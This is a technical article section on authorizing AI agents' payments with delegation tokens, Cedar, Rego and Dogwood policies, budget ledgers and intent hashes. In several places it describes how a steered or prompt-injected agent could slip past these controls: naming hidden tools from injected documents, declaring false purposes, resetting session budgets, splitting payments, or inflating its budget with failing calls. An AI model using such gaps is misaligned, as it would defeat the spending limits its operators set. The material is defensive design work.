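Suppose a supervisor has a token for three transfers and tries to delegate to two workers:

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls | Expires | Depth left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | write, `bank_account/transfers` | 3 | 10:00:30 | 2 | parent token |
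| Worker A | write, `bank_account/transfers` | 2 | 10:00:20 | 1 | valid |
| Worker B | write, `bank_account/transfers` | 2 | 10:00:45 | 1 | rejected |

Worker B's token fails because it would outlast the supervisor's by 15 seconds. A token limited to transfers to one supplier would also fail, even though it is narrower, because the resource has to stay the same. When a worker makes a call, the gateway checks the chain from the worker's token back to the one the policy engine signed, including whether any token in that chain has been revoked.

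If the supervisor moves Worker B's expiry time back to 10:00:30, both workers' tokens are valid, and the workers can make four transfers in total even though the supervisor's token allows only three. The rule compares each child token with its parent but not with its siblings. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao set no limit on the sum of the children's budgets, and they do not say that the gateway deducts a worker's calls from the supervisor's budget.

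Other token designs have the same gap. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that attenuation limits what each child may do but doesn't use anything up, so two children with equally narrow tokens can both spend the same remaining budget. Niyikiza (2026) proposed a similar format for agents in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, and a mailing-list reviewer, Neil, noted that the parent token remains valid after its holder derives a child.

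Closing the gap requires tracking how much of the budget has been delegated or spent. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as units that each have one owner, and delegation moves units from parent to child. In AESP, the component that holds the keys reserves a sub-agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and also charges the parent for everything the sub-agent spends. Either method needs records that both children's calls update or a budget divided between the children in advance. Two gateways that check only signatures and don't communicate would each accept a child's token without checking the children's total spending.

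### The SPT-Txn token chain

AGENTCAP can't narrow the resource when an agent delegates, but some other designs can. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) describes a chain of three types of signed token. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Coetzee submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not a standard, and the current version expires on January 20, 2027.

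The token chain starts with a Compliance Attestation Token (CAT), which sets the most an agent can do and how many times holders can delegate that authority. Each delegation adds a Capability Token (CT), whose scope must fit within its parent's and whose remaining delegation depth must be exactly one lower. The chain ends in a Transaction Token (TXN), which covers one transaction and should last only seconds. Every delegated token contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a more powerful parent. Anyone presenting a token must also prove they hold the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

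For example, a company might issue its purchasing agent a CAT for payments of up to $1,000 to suppliers 114, 115 and 116. The agent then delegates to a worker using a CT that lists only supplier 114 and omits the payment limit. Under the draft, the enforcement point enforces the limits of every token in the chain, so the $1,000 limit still applies. The enforcement point accepts a TXN for $800 to supplier 114 but rejects one for $1,200 or one to supplier 115.

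The draft also covers agents that request more access than they should have. A program can prove its identity to the issuer and request a scope, but the issuer grants only the part that its policy permits. Coetzee summarizes this as "identity, not entitlement". Without this policy check, the issuer would grant whatever scope a program declared.

The format may well change. The current revision corrects an error in an earlier one, which used the same name for both the CAT and the CT. Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), aims to converge with both SPT-Txn and Niyikiza's format.

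### Checking a token or asking the policy

An enforcement point can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer. In the Cedar and OPA examples so far, the enforcement point instead looks up the policy on every call.

Checking a token's signature is no faster than evaluating a small policy on the same computer. AGENTCAP's median time to verify a token was 79.9 microseconds, or 151.4 for a chain of three delegations, whereas Cedar took about 5 microseconds to decide a file-sharing request in its designers' tests, though the machines and tasks differed. Tokens save time when the policy engine is elsewhere on the network. According to AI SDK, its OPA package needs one network round trip per decision if OPA runs as a server, and none if the policy runs inside the application. Niyikiza favors tokens for delegation because the existing OAuth method for reducing a token's scope requires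 contacting the authorization server at every step. In AGENTCAP, the wrapper requests authority for each proposed call, the policy engine decides, and the gateway then verifies the result, so using tokens doesn't avoid the policy evaluation.

Revocation is simpler with a lookup because the next decision reflects any change the operator makes to the policy. For tokens, Birgisson and colleagues list four methods: very short lifetimes, conditions that require recent proof, outside records such as revocation lists, and splitting a credential so that the holder must collect a fresh part before using it. SPT-Txn can use signed revocation lists. Enforcement points store copies of the list and must not fetch a new one while deciding on a call, so a revocation takes effect only when the copy is updated. If the list is missing or has expired, they refuse the call. AGENTCAP's gateway checks revocation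 and the remaining budget on each call, so it needs current records even though the signature can be verified offline.

A token that nobody has revoked can still be out of date, because the policy may have changed since it was issued. Suppose AGENTCAP issues a `send_money` token at 10:00:00 and the company deletes the grant five seconds later. At 10:00:25, the gateway would still accept the token, because it checks the token and not the current policy. With a lookup, the engine would refuse the call if it had loaded the new policy. Loading can take time too, since an OPA server may fetch updates only periodically, and an application with a built-in policy keeps the old one until someone rebuilds and reloads it.

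The risk is small for one call within 30 seconds, but a delegated token that lasts a day would keep the old limits for a day. AESP reduces this risk by evaluating the policy on every request, but freezing an agent still doesn't recall payments it has already signed and released. A lookup on every call is probably the better default when the gateway can reach the policy engine quickly. Tokens are more useful when one agent delegates to another, or when the gateway belongs to a different organization.

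### Hiding tools an agent may never use

A policy can also determine which tools are offered to the model. AgentCore's gateway selects them using partial evaluation. As in Windley's planning step, Cedar evaluates the policies with part of the request unknown, in this case the call's arguments. The $1,000 permission from the previous section would allow some amounts, so the gateway lists `pay_supplier`. If no policy permits `delete_supplier`, the gateway leaves it out.

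AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that a listed tool may still be refused when the agent calls it. The policies apply only to tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts and resources, such as documents, and the gateway always lets agents list and read both. A strict tool policy therefore doesn't stop instructions injected into these documents from reaching the model.

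Vercel's AI SDK has a component for the same purpose, `opaCapabilityMiddleware`. A Rego rule returns a list of allowed tool names, and the component removes all other tools before the model receives its instructions. If the rule fails or returns something malformed, the model gets no tools. The policy writer has to maintain this list separately from the rules that decide on calls, so the two can become inconsistent. If the list omits a tool that those rules allow, the model never receives that tool. AgentCore derives both the tool list and the call decisions from the same policies.

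Hiding a tool from a model makes a call to that tool less likely, but the enforcement point still has to refuse the call, because an injected document can supply the tool's name. AWS's argument that a model can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore too strong.

### When the arguments change after the grant

AGENTCAP's token has no field for a call's arguments. The policy engine examines the recipient before it issues the token, but the gateway later checks only the action and resource against the token. If the recipient or amount changed between those two steps, the token would still match. The design relies on its trusted wrapper to forward the arguments that the engine examined. An SPT-Txn transaction token can instead contain a digest of the tool, its arguments and its target, which the enforcement point compares with the actual call.

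The tool can also change. Suppose the payment service adds an optional `currency` argument after the company has written its policy. A payment of £1,000 would pass the $1,000 limit, because the rule checks only the number. A digest doesn't prevent this, since it would cover the new argument along with the rest.

A Rego policy can guard against this by refusing arguments that its writer didn't know about. If the enforcement point passes on all of the tool's arguments under `arguments`, the rule could be:

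```rego
default allow := false

expected := {"supplier", "amount_cents"}

allow if {
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    object.keys(input.arguments) == expected
    is_number(input.arguments.amount_cents)
    input.arguments.amount_cents <= 100000
}
```

A call that includes `currency` now fails until someone reviews the change and updates the rule. A Cedar schema can enforce the same check if the application validates each request against it. But the schema must stay as it was when the company approved the tool, because one generated from the tool's latest description would accept the new argument as soon as it appeared there.

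## Monetary bounds on one payment and on many

The rule `amount_cents <= 100000` limits a payment to $1,000 only if the amount is a whole number of cents, the currency is the dollar and the payment service charges the amount in the call. A policy or enforcement point can check these conditions fairly easily. A limit on the day's total is harder to enforce because it also needs a record of earlier payments that stays correct when several payments happen at once.

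### The amount of a single payment

Many payment systems count in the smallest unit of a currency, so they record $800 as 80,000 cents. Recording dollars as decimals such as 19.99 is riskier because most programming languages store them in binary, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In JavaScript, 19.99 times 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction turns $19.99 into $19.98.

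Cedar has no numbers of this kind. According to Cedar's list of data types, its whole-number type, Long, uses 64 bits and goes up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, or about $92 quadrillion if amounts are stored in cents. A separate `decimal` type allows up to four digits after the point, which is enough for $799.99 but not for a price of $0.00015 per request. The validator accepts `decimal()` only when its argument is a string written in the policy, so the application has to convert each payment's amount to a decimal before sending the request. Cedar can compare two decimals but can't add them, so a rule about totals has to use whole numbers.

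A count of 100,000 in a currency's smallest unit is $1,000, ¥100,000 (the yen has no cents) or 100 Kuwaiti dinars (a dinar has 1,000 fils). In Rego, the operator can store one limit per currency:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    amount := input.context.amount_minor
    is_number(amount)
    amount > 0
    amount == floor(amount)
    amount <= data.max_payment[input.context.currency]
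}
```

If the currency isn't on the list or the amount is missing, the payment fails.

The line `amount > 0` is needed because a payment of minus $500 would pass any upper limit. The payment service may reject it, but if the enforcement point adds it to the day's total first, the total falls and makes room for other payments. *Concordat* (2026) reports such a fault in its software for running agents within budgets. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave part of its budget to another could end up with more than it started with. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

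An amount can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because the model supplied it. The enforcement point can compare it with a record that the model didn't write. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a policy that caps each refund at the original purchase price and allows one refund per order. If a shop's orders come to $40,000, a fully steered agent can refund at most $40,000. For supplier payments, the enforcement point could look up the invoice and pass its amount to Cedar as `invoice_cents`:

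```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless {
    context has amount_cents &&
    context has invoice_cents &&
    context.amount_cents == context.invoice_cents
};
```

This also blocks an amount sent as text, because Cedar's `==` returns false for values of different types, while `<=` would cause an error. The rule depends on the invoice record being correct. If the agent itself copies amounts from suppliers' PDFs into the accounting system, a false amount in a PDF ends up on both sides of the comparison. The rule also allows the agent to pay the same invoice twice unless something marks it as paid.

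### Limits in the Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport (OAP) specification has a fixed place for spending limits. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes two documents that the OAP engine reads on each call. The first is the passport, a signed credential that lists one agent's capabilities and limits. The sample passport sets a `max_per_tx` of 5000 and a `daily_cap` of 25000 for US dollars, but does not specify whether the amounts are in dollars or cents. The second document is the policy pack, which contains the rules for one kind of action, such as a refund, and applies to every agent that performs it.

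The sample refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. Each of its three rules describes a ground for refusal:

| Condition | Code returned with the refusal |
|---|---|
| `amount > limits.max_per_tx` | `oap.limit_exceeded` |
| `currency NOT IN limits.supported` | `oap.currency_unsupported` |
| `reason_code NOT IN limits.codes` | `oap.blocked_pattern` |

These rules are prohibitions, but they don't have the weakness of a Cedar forbid policy, because the engine refuses the call with the code `oap.evaluation_error` if a required field is missing or has the wrong type. A company would still need to close gaps in the sample. It requires the amount to be a number but sets no minimum, so a negative refund passes. The rule also reads a single `max_per_tx`, while the passport stores one for each currency, so an implementation has to select the right entry first.

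No rule in the sample pack uses `daily_cap`. OAP 1.0 evaluates each call separately, and its rules can't consult outside records.

### When a sum is too large for Cedar

Checking a daily limit usually means adding the new payment to what the agent has already spent. If amounts are in cents, the sum will not exceed Cedar's integer range unless someone supplies an absurdly large amount. Cryptocurrency sums can exceed it in ordinary use. Ethereum's software counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸ ether, so Cedar's largest integer represents only about 9.22 ether. Cedar can represent 5 ether, but adding 5 ether to 5 ether causes an overflow error.

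Suppose a company limits an agent to 8 coins a day. It can write the limit as a prohibition, alongside a general permit:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_coins", resource)
when { context.amount + context.sent_today > 8000000000000000000 };
```

Or it can write the limit as a permission and have no general permit:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_coins", resource)
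when { context.amount + context.sent_today <= 8000000000000000000 };
```

| Sent today | New payment | Sum | Prohibition | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 5 coins | 7 coins | allow | allow |
| 4 coins | 5 coins | 9 coins | refuse | refuse |
| 5 coins | 5 coins | error | **allow** | refuse |

Cedar skips a policy that ends in an error, as it does when the amount is missing. If the limit is written as a forbid policy, the general permit policy then allows the last payment, whereas if the limit is written as a permit policy, no policy allows the payment and Cedar denies it. The forbid policy blocks a payment slightly over the limit but fails to block a larger one, so a test just above the limit would not find the fault.

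Rewriting the comparison as `context.amount > 8000000000000000000 - context.sent_today` avoids the overflow as long as neither figure is negative. If it rounds payments up, the application could also count in billionths of a coin, which raises the maximum to about 9.22 billion coins. Strands Agents would refuse the payment under either version, because its toolkit denies any request on which a policy fails.

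### Limits on each payment and on the total

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, so the purchasing agent also has a daily limit. An agent stuck in a loop can repeat a valid payment until someone notices. Uchibeke acknowledges that OAP has this gap and calls deliberately exploiting it "structuring", the term for splitting a sum into payments too small to trigger a check. A draft of version 1.1 adds rules that keep a running total for each agent.

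Plain Cedar can't limit an agent's total spending by itself. It decides from the request, the policies and the data that the application supplies, and it keeps no record of earlier decisions. If it receives the same $1,000 request 50 times with the same data, it returns the same decision each time. The system therefore needs another way to track what the agent has spent, and designers have stored that record in tokens, in the context and in the engine's own history.

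A token can carry a starting budget, but a server then has to track what remains, as with AGENTCAP's tokens. *Concordat* splits the remaining budget between workers so that two of them can't spend the same money. An agent with $5,000 that gives one worker $1,000 and another $2,000 keeps $2,000 for itself. The workers can't overspend together, but one may run out while the other has money it doesn't need.

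The enforcement point can look up the total and pass it to the engine in the context of each request, as in the sample request for the purchasing agent. OpenFirma, software that checks agents' outgoing calls with Cedar, supplies a `budget_remaining` field. According to OpenFirma's *Policies*, the payment's details arrive in another field, `params`, as JSON text. Cedar can't extract a number from JSON text, so with only the standard fields, a policy can check the remaining budget but not the size of the payment. One of OpenFirma's sample rules treats `params` as a structured record anyway and forbids amounts over 100,000. Validation against OpenFirma's schema should reject that rule, and without validation Cedar would skip it on every payment. For split payments, OpenFirma computes running totals separately and adds them to the context.

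Strands supplies `call_count`, the number of times the agent has successfully used a tool in the session. According to its documentation, the condition `call_count < 5` for sending email makes the fifth call fail. That is true only if the count already includes the current call. Otherwise the count is four at the fifth call, and the call passes. Similarly, if a limit on total dollars is checked against a total that excludes the current payment, it could let through one more payment of any permitted size.

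The engine can record the calls it decides on and let policies refer to them. The policy writer then needs no separate counter, but the engine has to store events reliably and keep them in order. AWS's Dogwood takes this approach.

### Dogwood's events and operators

Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on past events, which go in a block that begins `when temporal`. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and permits and forbids combine in the same way. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that the interpreter turns each temporal condition into a context field, fills it from the event history and then passes the decision to Cedar. Dogwood therefore also supplies the past as context, but derives it from the policy instead of from code that each company writes.

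AgentCore records three kinds of event for each tool, listed in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

- A `request` event records a call that the policies allowed, with its arguments.
- A `response` event records a call that the tool completed successfully, with its arguments and results.
- An `error` event records a call that the policies refused or that failed in the tool.

Policies search these events with four main operators:

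| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h B` | B happened at least once in the past hour |
| `A since within 1h B` | B happened in the past hour, and A has held ever since |
| `count` | The number of matching events |
| `sum` | The total of one field, such as the amount, over the matching events |

A policy can use `since` to require that no payment has completed since the last approval, so each approval covers only one payment.

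The operators come from metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that formulas can refer to other points in time, "metric" that they can set time windows, and "first-order" that they can refer to data such as account numbers and amounts. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, define "since" over a numbered sequence of events with timestamps. In words, their definition is:

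```text
"A since B, within window I" is true at event i if
    B is true at some event j, where j <= i,
    the time between j and i falls in I, and
    A is true at every event after j, up to and including i.
```

`formerly` is the special case in which A is always true, so it only requires B to have happened. Because j can equal i, the current event can satisfy the condition by itself. In Dogwood, a policy that forbids a transfer if there was a transfer request in the past minute would forbid every transfer, since each request would match itself. Using `response` events avoids the problem, because the current call has no response yet.

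Hublet and colleagues also examine which rules a gate can enforce, separating events it can stop from events it can only observe. The gateway can enforce a spending limit if it can stop the payment that would exceed the limit. If the bank also deducts a monthly fee from the same budget, the gateway can't stop the fee and can only allow less spending afterward.

### A limit of 3,000, traced

AWS's documentation includes a policy that limits the transfers in a five-minute period. With shorter names, it looks like this:

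```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long).
        (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 5m (
                Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.amount: x
                } && tp(t)))) == spent
        && spent >= 3000
};
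```

The inner part finds every transfer request from the past five minutes and reads its amount as `x`. The variable `t` marks the event's place in the history, so two transfers of 1,000 count separately. The policy adds up the amounts, including the current one, and forbids the transfer if the sum is 3,000 or more. A separate permit allows transfers in general. Three transfers of 1,000 go as follows:

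| Transfer | Sum including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1,000 | 1,000 | allow |
| Second, 1,000 | 2,000 | allow |
| Third, 1,000 | 3,000 | refuse |

The third transfer would have brought the total to exactly 3,000, so a company that wants to allow that much needs to write `> 3000`. The refused transfer goes into the history as an error and doesn't count toward later sums, so a transfer of 900 could still follow. Transfers drop out of the sum once they are more than five minutes old. An agent that keeps spending up to the limit could therefore transfer nearly 864,000 in a day.

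Another AWS sample would not work as described. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) caps total trades in one session at $60,000, but the published code adds up a field from price lookups, so it never counts the trades. The cap is also a permit policy, and another permit in the same set allows any trade under $25,000. One matching permit is enough, so with both policies installed, a $20,000 trade would pass whatever the total was. Writing the cap as a forbid policy over trade requests, like the 3,000 limit, would fix both faults.

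### Three payments at the same moment

Agents can make several tool calls at once. InfoQ retells AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. The outcome depends on whether the policy adds up completed transfers (`response` events) or allowed requests (`request` events):

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
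| First, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third, $2,000 | $0 | **allow** | $6,000 | refuse |

None of the transfers has finished when the policy engine evaluates them, so the sum of responses is still zero each time and the agent sends $6,000. Adding the current amount to the completed ones doesn't help, because each transfer would then count as $2,000 by itself. The same problem can occur when one call closely follows another, because AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, and the second call can arrive before the first appears in the history. Strands's count of successful calls could fail in the same way if several calls start together.

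Adding up requests works because AgentCore handles only one authorization at a time within a session, so each decision includes the requests allowed before it. The sum can overstate spending, because a $2,000 transfer that the policy allows but the bank rejects still counts until it leaves the time window. Subtracting all errors would be worse, because they include calls that the policy refused and that were never counted as requests. An agent could then increase its remaining budget by attempting payments it knew would fail.

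### Reserving money before paying

The general remedy is to reserve the money before sending the payment. A ledger, which is a shared record of the budget, checks that the payment fits and reserves the amount in one atomic operation, meaning that no other payment can interrupt it. The enforcement point then sends the payment. The ledger counts the amount as spent if the payment succeeds and releases the reservation if it definitely fails.

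In a database, one statement can do the checking and reserving. This one reserves $800 from the purchasing agent's daily limit of $5,000 for payments without approval:

```sql
UPDATE daily_budget
SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 80000
WHERE day = '2026-12-05'
  AND spent_cents + reserved_cents + 80000 <= 500000;
```

The database changes the row only if the payment fits. If another gateway tries to update the same row, the database makes it wait and then checks that update's condition against the new figures. If no row changes, the enforcement point holds the payment for a person.

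A policy engine can't replace this step by reading the total from the context. Suppose the limit is $5,000, and two gateways each read a total of $4,500 and send Cedar a request for a $500 payment. Cedar allows both, because each request would bring the total to exactly $5,000, and the agent spends $5,500. The enforcement point can instead reserve the money, have Cedar evaluate the other rules, and release the reservation if Cedar denies the payment.

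*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that reservations keep spending within a budget B. The proof depends on one condition:

```text
reserved + committed <= B
```

The ledger accepts a reservation only if the reserved and committed amounts together will not exceed the budget B. Completing a payment moves its amount from "reserved" to "committed" without changing the sum, so the committed amount can't exceed B, however many agents share the budget and however often they retry. This limit applies to a single task. If a company gives each of ten tasks its own $5,000 budget, they can spend $50,000 in total. Limiting their combined spending requires reserving each payment against a budget that belongs to the person or company behind all ten.

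The proof doesn't cover how to learn whether a payment succeeded. If the bank's reply never arrives, releasing the reserved money may let the agent spend it twice. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money reserved while the outcome is unknown, and can later confirm the payment or treat the money as spent. This can leave the agent with less than it is entitled to, which is usually a smaller problem than overspending.

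Reservations also don't stop the agent from paying for the same thing twice. After a timeout, an agent may retry an $800 payment that had already gone through. The ledger reserves another $800, the total is still below $5,000, and the supplier receives $1,600. Single-use tokens don't prevent this if the agent can get a new token for each attempt. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls the problem semantic replay and proposes a component named CapLease to prevent it.

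CapLease keeps one permanent record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation of it. The record includes the number of times the action may run. When an agent asks again after a crash or from a new session, CapLease finds the existing record and grants nothing new. According to *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, this works only if retries of one confirmation keep the same identifier, since otherwise that confirmation could create several authorizations. CapLease counts executions, not dollars, so a company would need both CapLease and a monetary reservation.

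*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets. Its remedy uses Rust's type system, which can reject a program that tries to use the same piece of budget twice. The compiler can only check code within one program. Reservations shared by several customers across a network remain future work, so a company with several gateways needs some kind of ledger in the meantime.

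### Budgets that need an outside ledger

An AgentCore policy can use only events from the current session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so it can't total payments across a whole company. Whoever calls the gateway chooses the session identifier and can reset the total by choosing a new one. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The identifier is in a header of the web request, not in the tool's arguments, so a model that can only fill in arguments can't change it, but an agent that can run its own code might be able to.

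Other properties of sessions also reset or divide the total. AgentCore combines the session identifier with the user's identity, so two employees who use the same purchasing agent have separate histories and separate limits. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends the active sessions, so a change at noon would discard the morning's spending from the total. AWS also recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible, because each handles one authorization at a time, but a budget requires a session broad enough to include everything that counts against it.

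A condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours. This window is rolling, so a condition can't set a limit that resets at midnight. InfoQ reports that calendar-based windows are on Dogwood's roadmap. Each policy engine can hold 25 temporal policies with up to three temporal operators each.

| Budget | Is session history enough? |
|---|---|
| $500 for one hotel booking, made in one session | Yes, if the agent can't start another session |
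| $5,000 per calendar day across all sessions | No |
| $20,000 a month for one department | No |
| One total for several agents and employees with company cards | No |

The purchasing agent's limit of $5,000 a day needs an outside ledger because the agent may work in many sessions and the limit resets each day. A budget that includes card purchases also needs one because those payments never pass through the gateway. The session history is better suited to stopping a runaway agent partway through a task.

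AgentCore has a separate rate limiter that can count calls for each user. Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* lists requests, tokens and connections among the things it can limit, but not money. Combining a request limit with a limit on each payment gives a rough bound on total spending, since ten requests of at most $1,000 each can't spend more than $10,000. The limiter also counts requests that spend nothing, so it may stop the agent before it reaches that total.

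A company that ran Dogwood outside AgentCore could decide which events belong together, but it would have to build a trustworthy event log. That would mean authenticating events, protecting their timestamps, storing them durably and keeping customers' histories apart. InfoQ reports that AWS offers the open-source interpreter for learning and testing, not production. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine, but several machines sharing a budget would still need a common history. Dogwood's temporal conditions also don't support the formal analysis that Cedar does.

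Every payment depends on the ledger. If the gateway can't reach it, the gateway can't check the total and has to refuse or hold the payment. A company that can't accept such outages could divide the budget in advance, for example by giving each of two gateways $2,500 a day. Either gateway could then work without the other, but it might refuse a payment while the other still had money left.

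## Intent hashes and what they prove

The amount limits cap what the purchasing agent can spend, but an $800 payment to the wrong account passes all of them. To catch it, the enforcement point has to compare the pending payment with the one someone authorized. An intent hash is a short fingerprint of the authorized payment that allows this comparison even when the authorization came from another system or was given earlier.

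### Four meanings of "intent"

Designers of agent software use the word "intent" for four different things. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to pay Acme's latest invoice:

| Meaning | Example | Who produces it | Can the enforcement point trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's wish | The employee wants Acme to get what the company owes, once | The employee | No program can read it directly |
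| A purpose label | `pay_bill` | The model | No, because a steered model can choose any label |
| A structured description | $800, in US dollars, to supplier-114 | A person filling in a form, a program or a model | Only as far as it can trust the producer and the producer's sources |
| A digest of that description | 64 hexadecimal digits | The program that computes the hash | Yes, as an identifier of the description, if trusted code computed it |

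*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates the words the user typed, a classifier's reading of those words, and the part of that reading that the company's policies permit. The permitted part goes into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request allows. A certificate can narrow the company's policies but never widen them. If a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, the certificate allows one draft entry of about that amount, and the gateway rejects a call with 2350.

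A certificate that is too broad can stay within the company's policies and still allow more than the user asked for. In Zhu and Wang's trials with real models, no unsafe call ran to completion. The gateway accepted unsafe requests at rates between 9% and 27%, but only as drafts that never ran. They call the precision of the certificates the main remaining bottleneck.

Designs differ in who writes the description. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has a small language model draft it from the user's request, and fixed rules then correct details such as dates. A directory compiled by hand turns phrases like "my manager" into addresses. If a phrase isn't in the directory and the request doesn't give the address, the system blocks the call or asks the user. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) takes the user's authority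 only from structured parts of the message, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. In this design, models can propose actions but never decide on them. This leaves less room for misreading, and the design suits supplier payments because an invoice system already has fields for the payee and the amount.

### Purpose labels

AGENTCAP's tokens include a purpose label that the model picks from a list in the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the label to stop a token issued for one purpose from serving an unrelated one, not as evidence of good behavior. The audit log records the label with each decision to issue a token. An agent steered by an injected document can still declare `pay_bill` while paying an attacker, so AGENTCAP relies on a separate check of where the recipient came from to stop that payment.

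*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires on December 10, 2026, proposes a much fuller declaration. The agent has to state its goal, the basis of its reasoning and its confidence before each action. The enforcement component signs and logs the declaration before Cedar evaluates the request, so the agent can't rewrite it afterward. Reviewers can then compare what the agent declared with what it did.

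The draft also lets Cedar policies read the declaration, which is riskier. One sample policy permits a payment if the agent reports that it is following an instruction. A model that has mistaken a line in an invoice for an instruction could report this too, so the policy would permit the kind of payment it should stop. Another sample compares a field with null, which Cedar doesn't have.

Sato acknowledges that a declaration isn't proof and adds a check for inconsistencies. After each action, the enforcement component compares only the names of the declared and executed actions. An agent that declares `ProcessPayment` and pays the wrong supplier therefore passes the check, which runs only after the money has been sent.

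Labels are safer when they can only restrict the agent. Under Sato's draft, if the agent asks for human judgment, the action waits for a person even when Cedar permits the action. An agent that falsely omits this request can still do only what the other policies allow. For facts that the agent has a reason to misstate, the draft uses the component's own records. For example, the number of earlier refusals comes from the log, and the component must not accept the agent's figure.

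### From a payment to a hash

An intent hash covers the structured description. The check has six steps:

1. A trusted program writes the authorized payment as a complete object, leaving no field for the model to fill in later.
2. The program converts the object to canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing it.
3. It applies a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits.
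4. It signs the hash or stores it where the agent can't change it.
5. When the agent makes a call, the enforcement point converts that call to canonical form and hashes it.
6. The enforcement point lets the call through only if the two hashes are equal.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so equal hashes show that the canonical texts are equal.

Suppose the authorized payment is:

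```json
{"payee": "supplier-114", "currency": "USD", "amount_minor": 80000}
```

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, the usual canonical form for JSON. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, and writes every number and string in one way. The payment becomes:

```json
{"amount_minor":80000,"currency":"USD","payee":"supplier-114"}
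```

The table shows what happens to different versions of the call:

| Call about to run | Same hash? |
|---|---|
| Same fields in a different order | yes |
| Amount written as `80000.0` or `8e4` | yes |
| Payee `supplier-115` | **no** |
| Payee `SUPPLIER-114` | **no** |
| Amount `80001` | **no** |
| Amount `"80000"` (text) | **no** |
| No currency | **no** |

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but other specifications build on it. One is the Internet-Draft *Intent Admission Assertions for Agentic Systems* (Jiang et al., 2026), which expires on December 25, 2026. In this design, a server at the system's entry point authenticates the sender, checks the policy and obtains consent if the policy requires it. It then signs a short-lived token containing a digest of the request's RFC 8785 form. The program that performs the action verifies the signature and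 checks the digest against the request, so it doesn't have to trust the relays in between. It also has to check that the action's arguments fall within the scope the server admitted, because an agent may turn one request into several calls.

Two genuine $800 payments to the same supplier would have the same hash if the object contained only the amount, currency and payee. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an enforcement layer that executes only one request per hash. When Fatmi sent it a million copies of one request, it never executed the request twice. That rule would also make next month's genuine $800 payment look like a duplicate. Adding an invoice number to the object would give the two payments different hashes. The payment protocol that *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes for the company ChainIT includes a one-time number, along with the payer, the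 fees and the period in which the payment is valid.

### Numbers, missing fields and lists

The enforcement point refuses a valid payment if the canonical form preserves an irrelevant difference. Removing a relevant difference is more dangerous, because it lets a different payment through.

Requests that differ only in a long number can have the same hash. RFC 8785 uses JavaScript's number format, which can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991. A typical JavaScript program reads the account numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 as the same number, so otherwise identical payments to the two accounts would have the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Ordinary amounts are better written as whole numbers of cents, because the text values `"800.00"` and `"800.0"` give different hashes.

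Software that uses another canonical form may treat numbers differently. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signing the responses of language models, follows RFC 8785, which writes 1 and 1.0 the same way. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, the result depends on how the software represented the number before canonicalization. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) reports that changing 34 to 34.0, the same value, changed an existing checksum for JSON data. If one program authorizes payments and another checks them, the company should test both on the same examples. *OpenAgenet* recommends that such tests cover numbers, null values, special characters and omitted fields.

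RFC 8785 doesn't fill in default values, because JSON has no such concept. If the payment service assumes dollars when a call has no currency, calls with and without `"USD"` do the same thing but have different hashes. The enforcement point would then refuse a valid payment. A worse failure is possible when the authorized description and the call both leave out the currency. The hashes match, but if the service's default has since changed to euros, the supplier receives €800 instead of $800. The program that writes the description should therefore fill in every default before hashing.

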